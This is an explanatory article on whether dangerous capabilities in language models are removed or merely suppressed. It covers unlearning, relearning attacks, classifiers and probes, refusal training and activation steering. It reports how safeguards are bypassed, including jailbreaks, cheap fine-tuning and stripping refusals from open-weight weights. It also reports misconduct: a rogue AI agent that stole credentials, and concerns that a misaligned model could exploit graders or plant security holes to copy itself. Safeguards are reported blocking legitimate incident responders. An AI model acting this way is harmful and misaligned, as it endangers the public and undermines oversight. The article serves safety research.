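# Removing a capability from an AI model versus suppressing it

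## What it means to remove a capability and what it means to suppress it

A large language model is a program that generates text after training on an enormous body of writing. Because that writing covers almost everything people write about, the model can help with tasks its developer never chose, and a few of those could do serious harm, such as making a virus more transmissible or breaking into a hospital's computers. To prevent this, a developer can either suppress the ability, which leaves it in the model but keeps it from showing in the output, or remove it, which produces a model that lacks it. An ordinary user will rarely notice the difference, because the model doesn't answer the question about the virus in either case, but it matters when somebody tries to recover the ability.

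Virology is the standard example, but it is an awkward one because some users have good reason to want the same knowledge that others should not get. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) points out that the knowledge behind vaccine manufacture overlaps with the knowledge behind biological weapons.

### What is inside a language model

A model consists of an architecture, which fixes the order of the calculations, and weights (or parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. Large models have many billions of weights. Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) describe the core of a language model as a function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary.

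Training lowers the next-token loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. A high loss on virology papers means the model predicts them badly, which is a crude sign that it has not learned their content.

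Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one position at a time and whose units are called neurons. In a mixture-of-experts model, a block has several MLPs, called experts, and a learned router that sends each token to a few of them. The router learns whatever division lowers the loss, which need not follow subject lines, so there may be no single virology expert to remove. Activations are the numbers that all these parts compute while the model processes a particular text. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed until the model is trained again. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on far less data than the initial training.

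Researchers usually measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a biology question that asks what mutations consistently appeared when H5N1 bird flu spread through the air in a mammalian model. The questions are harmless in themselves, but they stand in for knowledge too dangerous to publish in a test.

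### Where to draw the line

Roland and colleagues define a capability informally as the ability to perform a particular type of task. A model can have that ability without displaying it. Harding and Sharadin, who borrow from the philosophy of human abilities, say a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They identify the model with the core function, so content filters and the developer's hidden instructions count as background conditions. On that account, a filter can only change what the surrounding system lets through and leaves the model's capabilities intact.

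Suppression stops a capability from showing in outputs while the weights still support it. Removal leaves the weights no better able to support the capability than those of a model never trained for it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) call this comparison model an oracle and train it on the same data, minus everything directly related to the unwanted capability. An oracle for virology has still trained on text about cells and proteins and may well get some virology questions right, so removal does not require performance any lower than that.

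Other papers draw the line elsewhere, which causes a good deal of confusion about unlearning, the further training that tries to take knowledge out of a finished model. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts a capability as concealed if a prompt, a password or a trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased otherwise. It classes unlearning as erasure, even though it accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reserves "removal" for eliminating the influence of chosen training data on the weights, and classes most unlearning of generative models as output suppression. The same procedure can therefore be called erasure in one paper and suppression in another, even when the papers hardly disagree about the facts. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*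 (2026), a survey, adds a middle category for knowledge that is weaker in the model's internal representations but still partly recoverable.

A test with prompts alone may be good enough for a developer who keeps the model's weights private. That test is inadequate once someone else can retrain the model, which is the case the stricter definition is meant to cover.

### One capability under six safeguards

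Suppose a developer's training text includes several thousand virology papers. With data filtering, the developer removes them before training, so the weights end up holding general biology plus whatever virology the filter missed. With a deletable module, the developer trains on the papers but directs most of what the model learns from them into a separate set of weights, and later sets those weights to zero (ablation). The only virology left is whatever leaked into the other weights. This assumes nobody kept a copy of the module. A company that switches the module off for the public and on for vaccine researchers still has the capability on its servers.

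Unlearning starts from a model that has already trained on the papers and pushes its output on virology towards error or noise. This changes the weights, but Roland and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a few examples can rapidly bring the capability back, which suggests that most of what supported it survives. Refusal training also changes the weights, using examples of requests the model should decline, but it doesn't try to remove the virology knowledge. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, place training on demonstrations and on human preferences among the methods that mainly suppress capabilities.

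Activation steering changes a model's activations during a run but leaves its weights unchanged. For example, the operator may add a fixed list of numbers to the activations to make refusal more likely. The original behaviour returns as soon as the operator stops. An output filter changes neither the weights nor the activations. It is a second program that withholds the model's answer, which may be complete and correct. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter has to recognise what it blocks, so it has probably been trained on that material. Their example is Spiderman, but the same reasoning applies to virology. The system as a whole may therefore contain knowledge that the model itself lacks.

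### Why identical outputs settle so little

Many settings of the weights produce the same outputs. For example, a model's earlier layers might still compute the right answer to a virology question while its last layer doesn't use it. On a written test, that model could be indistinguishable from the oracle.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) puts this in terms of information theory. Write S for the sensitive answer, H for the model's internal states and Y for its output. Since the model computes Y from H, the output can reveal no more about S than the internal states do:

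I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; H)

Here I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The paper derives an upper bound on the left side, which a change to the decoder (the stage that turns internal states into tokens) can make very small. It also derives a lower bound on the right side, which depends only on the rest of the network and stays above zero whatever the decoder does. The bounds show that a model can stop expressing knowledge it still contains. They don't show that this happens in every unlearned model, since a method that changes the earlier layers could in principle lower both sides. Experiments also suggest that knowledge can remain after the outputs change. When Lee and colleagues trained a model until its outputs matched an oracle's, it still relearned the missing subject much faster than the oracle did.

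If researchers cannot tell two such models apart by their outputs, they have to change the weights and compare how the models respond. A relearning test fine-tunes the treated model and an oracle, which never learned the capability, on the same measured amount of data from the removed domain and records how much of the capability each model gains. (Researchers call the data for the capability they want to remove the forget set, and the data for the capabilities they want to keep the retain set.) If the capability is still in the treated model's weights but disconnected, a small adjustment reconnects it, and the treated model relearns faster than the oracle. If both learn at the same pace, probably little of the capability remained in the weights.

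Testers deliberately keep these attacks small. Roland and colleagues use 512 sequences, about half a million tokens, and keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses 50 documents and at most 500 training steps, on the reasoning that a small attack shows how easily the behaviour returns, while the result of a large one would mostly reflect the amount of computation used. Lee and colleagues repeat the attack at several learning rates, which control the size of each adjustment, and judge the model by the most successful attack so that a poorly chosen rate doesn't make it look robust.

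Removal is therefore a matter of degree. Any capable model will learn virology from enough virology text, and Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery even from models with filtered training data if the attacker has substantially more data or computing. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a small model needed 13 million tokens of biology text to return to the untreated model's loss after unlearning, and 85 to 92 million after data filtering, depending on how strict the filter was. *TRIAGE* makes claims only about the order of methods at a fixed budget, because a stronger attack would recover more from every model. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) observes that degrees of removal fit poorly with privacy law, which assumes that data is either deleted or not.

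### Who might want the capability back

Whether 13 million tokens is a serious obstacle depends on who is trying. A user behind an interface can only send and read text, so filters, refusals and steering all stand in the way. The user can still try rephrasing or jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a refusal. In November 2025 the International AI Safety Report (2025) put sophisticated attackers' success rate at around half when they had ten attempts. But the developer can monitor the traffic, close accounts and repair the filter.

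Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's servers, so customers can change the weights without seeing them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts experiments by Qi and colleagues, who showed that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples, costing under 20 cents through OpenAI's service, could compromise the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model. Refusal training alone is a poor defence against these customers. Filters hold up better because the provider still runs them. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that fine-tuning defeats safeguards inside the weights, while controls outside the model can persist.

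Someone who has the weights also escapes those controls, whether they stole a closed model or, more simply, downloaded an open-weight one, which anyone can run and alter. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) lists the data, the training objective, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates as things such an attacker controls. Nobody can make the attacker run the filter or apply the steering. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) accordingly treats filters as useful at deployment but no protection against changes to the weights. The attacker's one constraint is that the model has to stay coherent and useful, so a defence can also succeed by making the harmful version worthless.

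The fourth possible adversary is the model itself, when it acts as an agent and carries out long tasks with software tools. Barez and colleagues report concerns that a model whose goals differ from its developer's could exploit the known biases of the people who grade it, or insert security holes into users' code in order to copy itself elsewhere. Refusal training is poorly suited to this threat, because it governs responses to harmful requests and there may be no harmful request. Barez and colleagues suggest that unlearning could instead remove the model's knowledge of its own situation, such as how its developers train and deploy it. How well suppression would hold presumably depends on the agent's access. An agent that can reach its own weights and run training software is in much the same position as a thief who has copied them.

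### How much assurance a developer can give

Suppose a treated model scores 25% on WMDP and refuses every dangerous request in a test suite. These results show good behaviour on the cases tested, which is the weakest kind of assurance. Bogen and colleagues add that a multiple-choice test does not test the open-ended reasoning a model could apply to facts the user supplies.

It is more useful to the developer to measure how much data and how many training steps a particular attack needed to recover the capability. But this covers only the attacks somebody tried. A better attack may need less, so the measurement is only an upper bound on what an attacker needs.

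A proof would be stronger still, and proofs exist for some kinds of unlearning. In exact unlearning, the developer organises training so that deleting an example takes less retraining but gives the same guarantee as retraining from scratch without it. Approximate methods change the existing weights, with a proof that the result is mathematically similar to a retrained model under stated assumptions. According to Bogen and colleagues, researchers developed nearly all the approximate methods for older systems that sort inputs into fixed categories, and these methods do not transfer easily to generative models.

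A more basic difficulty is that these proofs concern the influence of particular documents, and a capability can have other sources. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because he appears in some of the personal photographs it was trained on. Similarly, a proof that a model never trained on a given virology paper would not rule out its having learned the same material from other sources.

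### Whether true removal is possible, or necessary

*SoK* (2025), a systematisation of research on unlearning in language models, separates methods intended for removal from those intended for suppression, and questions whether it is practical to demand removal. True removal often requires modifying all of a model's weights, which is hard to do at scale and may make the model less useful. It is also hard to guarantee that the erasure is complete and irreversible. The paper considers suppression more pragmatic, since it aims only to stop the model from outputting sensitive or copyrighted content, and developers can apply it to the input, the internal states or the output scores.

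Bogen and colleagues doubt that removal is always the right aim. They argue that in many cases, suppression is what the interested parties care about. They allow exceptions, such as when a person objects that a company used their data without consent. Hiding that data from users may then be no remedy.

Siddiqui and colleagues want hard limits on dangerous capabilities that hold even against an adversary, and they say permanent erasure is often the ultimate aim. They concede that unlearning may leave traces from which a capability can re-emerge.

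Much of this disagreement comes from having different adversaries in mind. A novelist who wants a chatbot to stop reproducing a book may be satisfied with a good filter, but a filter offers very little protection against misuse of bioweapons knowledge in an open-weight model. The technical doubts in *SoK* apply to models that have already trained on the unwanted material. Training a model on well-filtered data comes close to removal by construction. For a published model, removal would be enough, even if it were imperfect and unproven, if recovering the capability took about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it, because the published weights would then give an attacker no head start.

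## Filters and monitors placed around a model

A company that keeps its model's weights on its own servers can check everything users send and everything the model returns. Most of these checks are classifiers, programs that score a text for how likely it is to be harmful. The system blocks any text that scores above a threshold the company chooses. These checks suppress a capability rather than remove it. Developers of hosted models rely on them heavily, partly because they can do some things that deletion can't.

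### A request on its way through

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that checks both users' questions and the model's answers. If a user asks how to make a virus spread more easily between mammals, the question first goes to an input classifier, a language model fine-tuned only to spot forbidden requests. If the question scores below a threshold, the main model starts to answer, and a second classifier scores the answer as the model writes it.

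The output classifier has to judge an unfinished text, because chatbots show their answers word by word and nobody can take back a paragraph that the user has already read. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained it to predict, from the tokens so far, whether the complete answer will turn out harmful. Write y = 1 for a harmful answer and t₁ … tₖ for its first k tokens. At every k the classifier estimates

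p(y = 1 | t₁ … tₖ)

and training penalises the gap between that estimate and the correct label for the whole answer, added up over all k. As soon as an estimate crosses the threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

The "constitution" in the title is a list, in ordinary language, of what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each category. The team then translates and paraphrases these examples, and adds harmless text so that the classifiers don't learn to block anything that mentions a chemical. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without retraining the main model.

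A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, replaced this pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the question that prompted it. This helps because some answers that look innocent alone are plainly dangerous when read with the question. The new classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair, so they put one that uses less compute in front of it. This first classifier checks all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to the exchange classifier, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage usually leads only to a second check, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive without annoying many users.

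### Reading the model's activations

The cheapest first stage doesn't read the text at all. While the main model processes an exchange it computes activations anyway, and a probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. (Unlike activation steering, a probe leaves them as they are.) The simplest kind, a linear probe, is one line of arithmetic:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at one token, w and b are numbers fixed by training, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

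Training a probe to work on live text is harder, because the labels describe whole exchanges but the probe has to score each token. Two conversations can open with the same harmless sentences before one turns to nerve agents, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of one half throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving the most weight in training to the tokens where the probe's score for harm is already highest, so a low score on a harmless opening is barely penalised. They also average the scores over 16 tokens, which stops a single odd word from setting off the alarm.

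In the final system, a linear probe scores every exchange. When the score passes a threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, also scores the exchange, and the system decides based on a weighted sum of the two scores (0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier). Combining a probe with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers, probably because two text classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, while the probe's mistakes are more often different.

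### What the current systems catch, and at what price

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of their system. They invited 405 people to attack the first, a strict prototype, and offered rewards of up to $15,000. The attackers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a single method that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. The second, more practical version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

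Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They paid testers to try to extract answers to eight questions, and called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got usable answers to more than five.

| Design | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
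| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the oldest design adds roughly a quarter to the cost of running the model, as Sharma and colleagues measured, the newest adds less than 1%. The refusal rate for the newest design is fairly reliable because it comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the classifiers scored without blocking anything. The rate includes correct flags as well as false ones, but nearly all traffic is harmless, so the rate of false refusals must be close to it. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the old design has a rate of 0.073% in their table, which suggests that most of the improvement came from something other than the new architecture.

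The vulnerability counts are much less reliable. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find between three and four vulnerabilities, so finding only one is encouraging but could be partly luck. The four designs also guarded different models, and the test questions and rewards changed between tests. Skilled testers have got past every kind of filter and monitor described here.

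Cyberattack requests are harder to classify than requests about nerve agents because so much legitimate work looks like an attack. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect attack requests from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They applied the probes only to what users sent, not to the model's answers. Prompts to Gemini can run to a million tokens, and a few harmful lines barely change an average taken over a very long prompt. A probe that averages its score over the whole prompt therefore missed 99% of the attack requests placed among very long stretches of code. The probe they chose instead uses the highest average over any ten-token window, and it missed 3%.

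That probe's other results vary widely with the type of request. It missed about 9% of short attack requests, 26% of those that built up over several turns of conversation and 42% of those produced by an automated red team, an AI model set to attack the system. It raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. Kramár and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash itself as the classifier. Flash missed fewer of the multi-turn and red-team attacks (14% and 21%), but it flagged 14% of the harmless security questions and cost over 10,000 times as much to run. The best arrangement used the probe for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Flash. This gave a lower overall error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide. The work has informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini in public use.

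The chosen probe has an overall error of 2.6% despite a miss rate of 42%, because Kramár and colleagues count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

### Why false alarms dominate

The volume of requests explains that weighting. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000, or 100 in total, is harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests stops 95 and misses 5. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless requests, that adds about 50,000 false alarms. Only about one flagged request in 530 is then harmful, even though the classifier is right more than 99% of the time.

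If reviewers spend two minutes on each flag, they need nearly 1,700 hours a day, or more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% would stop four more harmful requests but would not reduce the number of false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05%, about the rate of the newest Anthropic system, would leave about 5,000 false alarms, and one flag in 54 would be genuine. For half the flags to be genuine, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 100,000.

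The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption that nobody outside the companies can check, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If harmful requests were ten times as common, false alarms would still outnumber true ones by more than fifty to one at the 0.5% rate.

Counting flags per account instead of judging single requests helps a good deal. With the same classifier, someone who sends 20 harmful requests can expect about 19 flags, while an ordinary user who sends 20 requests can expect 0.1. Accounts with one or two flags in 20 requests are harder to judge. They could belong to a security professional whose harmless questions are flagged 6.7% of the time, as with the probe on Gemini, or to an attacker who mixes a little harmful work with a lot of routine work. To tell them apart, somebody has to read the conversations and find out who is asking.

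### What happens after a flag

In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, including five cases that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes one from May 2026, in which a user wanted help with a grant application for work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The project aimed to make the virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked the request. The investigation that followed found a link to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians.

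Another case involved a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu in mammals. The classifiers blocked the researcher from using the more capable models, so the work continued on weaker ones. Anthropic judged that Claude had given only limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.

Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and passed some findings to governments and other AI companies. The same research could also lead to a vaccine. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the people involved are working scientists, and the company says it cannot assert that they meant any harm.

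A filter leaves a record that an investigator can follow up, and the findings can go into next month's classifier. Deletion offers nothing comparable. A model trained without virology might have given the chikungunya applicant a poor draft, but that alone would have given Anthropic no reason to ask who wanted it. A filter also allows responses between full access and none, such as access to weaker models in the bird flu case. A developer who discovers after release that a deletion was too narrow has to alter the model itself, and one who discovers it was too broad has to teach the material again.

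The report is still a company's account of its own successes. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* notes that Anthropic presents these as its most notable and novel cases, not as typical misuse. Readers cannot tell from them how many similar projects the classifiers missed. Bans are also a fairly weak sanction. The operator banned in the chikungunya case came back under new identities. The operator's platform also had a fallback that sent prompts Claude rejected to models with looser safeguards, where Anthropic's filters do not apply.

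### The responders who could not get an answer

In July 2026, filters hindered a security team that was responding to an attack. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The agent had stolen credentials and moved between several internal clusters over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the security team wanted AI models to go through the log and work out what the intruder had touched.

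Hugging Face's team first tried to analyze the break-in with leading commercial models. This required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, Hugging Face said, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran it on their own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face doesn't say how much time the team lost to the blocked requests, or whether a classifier stopped them or the models themselves refused, which is hard for a customer to tell. Fortune (2026) observed that the switch to a Chinese model got even more attention than the break-in.

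A better classifier might not have helped. The responders and an attacker could paste in exactly the same commands, and a classifier that sees only the text can't distinguish between them without knowing who is asking. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI, whose technology had powered the rogue agent, added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme the following week. Such a programme relaxes the safeguards for users the company has vetted. That seems the right kind of remedy, but it works best for defenders who sign up before they are attacked.

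The affair drew calls to loosen the safeguards. Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued that defenders everywhere need powerful models without restrictions. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. Looser safeguards carry an equally real risk, since attackers in other recent cases had persuaded models that they were doing defensive work. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before they need it.

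### Keeping hold of the weights

GLM-5.2 was useful to the responders because no provider ran a classifier on their exchanges with it, and it would be just as useful to an attacker for the same reason. The catch rates that Anthropic and Google report are all for systems that the developer operates, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without those systems. That includes the probes, since a probe is a set of numbers separate from the model's weights.

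The filters around a closed model therefore work only as long as its weights are protected from theft. Anthropic appears to accept this. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company is setting up new computing systems to guard its weights and has delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, partly to do this kind of work.

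### Releases that wait for better filters

The same announcement, on 30 November 2026, made filters a condition for putting new models on the market. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models until its misuse classifiers improve, because the models have the capability and the company doesn't yet trust the classifiers to suppress it.

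How much the company is giving up is open to dispute. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, notes that Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, only three weeks earlier, and describes the hold as covering only some newer models. It also objects that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Outsiders could judge better if Anthropic stated the catch rate and false-alarm rate at which it would end the hold.

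Part of the improvement may come from monitors that translate a model's internal activity into text, whereas a probe returns one number for a type of harm chosen in advance. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the company now runs monitors based on such translation tools in production. In principle, a written description could alert a reviewer to something that nobody had trained a probe to find. Lindsey's team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

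## Refusal training and activation steering inside a model

A developer can also suppress a capability inside the main model, either by training the model to decline dangerous requests or by steering its activations while it runs. The trained refusal behavior is stored in the weights, so unlike a filter, it is included when someone downloads the model.

### Teaching a model to decline

Refusal training starts after a model's initial training, when the model has already learned whatever it will learn about viruses and explosives. The developer usually begins by fine-tuning the model on examples of good replies, then uses reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and another program scores them, giving high scores to refusals of dangerous requests. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely.

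In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3, a model trained in this way, for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. When they phrased the request as a dry engineering problem, o3 worked through the calculations and answered in full. When the wording was slightly more suspicious, o3 refused. Both prompts asked for the same information, so o3 can't have refused because it lacked that information.

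*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that some of a model's activations group requests by whether they are harmful, while others group them by whether the model goes on to refuse. The two groupings don't always match. This supports the view that refusal is a learned response, separate from the model's understanding of the request.

OpenAI's answer to the brittleness of refusals was to grade the reply instead of the request. In training GPT-5, released in 2025, it gave each reply a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and used their product as the reward:

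r = h · s

A complete recipe for something dangerous gets no reward, because its safety score, s, is 0. A curt refusal is perfectly safe but may score only 0.2 for helpfulness, while a general explanation that stays within the rules might score 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as far as the policy allows. Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic to compare two models that differed only in this part of their training. The model with the new training was safer on requests that could have a good or a bad purpose, about as safe on openly malicious ones, and more helpful overall.

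This method suppresses the capability better but still doesn't remove it. The scoring programs receive only the prompt and the final reply, so nothing penalises knowledge that doesn't appear in the reply. The method probably relies on some of that knowledge, since a model that gives the harmless part of an answer has to recognise where the harmful part begins.

### Open-weight models without refusals

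Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals. In May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered with one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report carried by WXXI News. In a broader count covering January 2024 to March 2026, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Compressed copies, merged models and related datasets brought the total to 12,360 repositories.

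Also in May 2026, the Financial Times tried it on Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta. The newspaper used a freely available tool and needed less than ten minutes and no specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model then answered a question about lethal doses of ricin that the original had refused. The answer almost certainly drew on knowledge already in the weights, since it is hard to see how anyone could teach a model toxicology in that time. A model that never refuses can still be wrong, and the published account doesn't say whether the answers were accurate.

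Google told the newspaper that the problem was "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Some people want such models for legitimate reasons, including cybersecurity research and catching criminals, according to Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests models for safety and who spoke to NPR. Still, the test suggests that once a developer publishes a model's weights, refusal training will delay a determined user by only minutes.

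### Pushing the activations in a chosen direction

To steer a model towards refusing, a researcher collects one set of prompts that it refuses and another that it answers, and records its activations on both at a chosen layer. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector:

v = (average activations on the first set) − (average activations on the second set)

The operator then adds a multiple of v to the activations h every time the model runs:

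h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the size of the shift. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) on refused prompts and (1, 2) on answered ones. Then v is the difference, (2, −1). If a new prompt produces (2, 2) and α is 0.5, adding αv gives (3, 1.5), which is closer to the refusal average. The later layers then use these altered values.

In Llama 2 7B, a layer has 4,096 such numbers, so steering at one layer adds roughly 4,000 multiplications and 4,000 additions per token to the billions the model already does. Finding v takes a few hundred examples and no training. However, v is specific to one version of a model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that further training after the initial training changes a model's refusal direction, and that a direction taken from the earlier version has limited effect on the later one.

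The effect of steering depends on the vector's direction. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared learned vectors with random ones of the same length. The learned vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by about 12 percentage points on average, while the random ones had almost no effect.

### What a stronger push costs

The model uses the same activations for everything else it does, so adding v can also disrupt its arithmetic or how it interprets the question. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that people currently choose α by trial and error. If α is too small, the behaviour hardly changes, and if it is too large, the model's overall performance drops. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) finds that when steering is applied within the attention layers, part of the damage comes from attention heads shifting to different parts of the text.

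Raj measured the trade-off in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each model, Raj pushed seven behaviours, including refusal, flattery and hallucination, both up and down, for a total of 56 cases. For each case, Raj looked for the most effective α that kept the loss on three general tests within a fixed limit, then tested that same α on new questions.

With a budget of one percentage point of lost ability, no push was acceptable in 32 of 56 cases. Of the other 24, only 9 (37.5%) passed on the new questions. In nearly all of the 24, the push still changed the behaviour as intended, so the failures came from lost ability. With a budget of three points, 40 of 55 cases passed (72.7%), and raising the budget to five points added little. Raj cautions that the one-point result may partly reflect statistical noise, because the rule required confidence that the loss was within budget and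 the tests had a limited number of questions.

The three-point budget also applied only to the tests Raj had chosen. The same settings lowered scores by about 10 points on average on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that was not one of those tests. That figure is rough because Raj used only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases.

The result for refusal is more worrying for anyone who wants to use steering as a safeguard. Raj used multiple-choice questions to choose the settings, then had the models write freely and scored how strongly they refused on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering towards refusal slightly lowered the average, from 2.62 to 2.51, instead of raising it. There were only 24 prompts, so the fall may be due to chance, but a developer who saw only the multiple-choice results would have expected a clear rise.

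Other experiments have had more success with free text. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) steered towards the model's usual helpful-assistant character in nine languages. The share of harmful requests that got clear and useful help fell from 51.1% to 22.9%. This is a large drop for a method that takes little compute, but it did not eliminate harmful help.

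### Steering only when something looks wrong

Much of the cost comes from pushing on every prompt, including the harmless ones. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) lists several methods that try to act only on malicious prompts. One of them, *AlphaSteer* (2025), replaces the fixed vector with one computed from the activations themselves:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ is the steering strength and Δ is a matrix, built so that Δh is close to zero for ordinary prompts and large for malicious ones. As λ rose, the model resisted more jailbreaks while its scores on ordinary tasks stayed about the same.

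Another approach is to set a limit. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had models play 275 roles, such as a pirate, a ghost or a lawyer, and compared the activations with those of the model's ordinary assistant character. The difference gave them a direction v, which they could use to measure how far a conversation had drifted from that character. With v scaled to length 1, the measure is p = v · h, and their method, activation capping, keeps it from falling below a threshold τ:

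h′ = h + max(0, τ − p) v

If p is already above τ, the added term is zero. On 1,100 jailbreak prompts that relied on role-play, the best settings cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose those settings from many combinations of layers and thresholds using these same measurements, so the results on new tests would probably be somewhat worse. They used open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, none of which were frontier models at the time.

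### Turning a single feature up or down

A vector made from two averages picks up every difference between the two sets of prompts, including ones that have nothing to do with refusing. Researchers who want a cleaner direction often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate small network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

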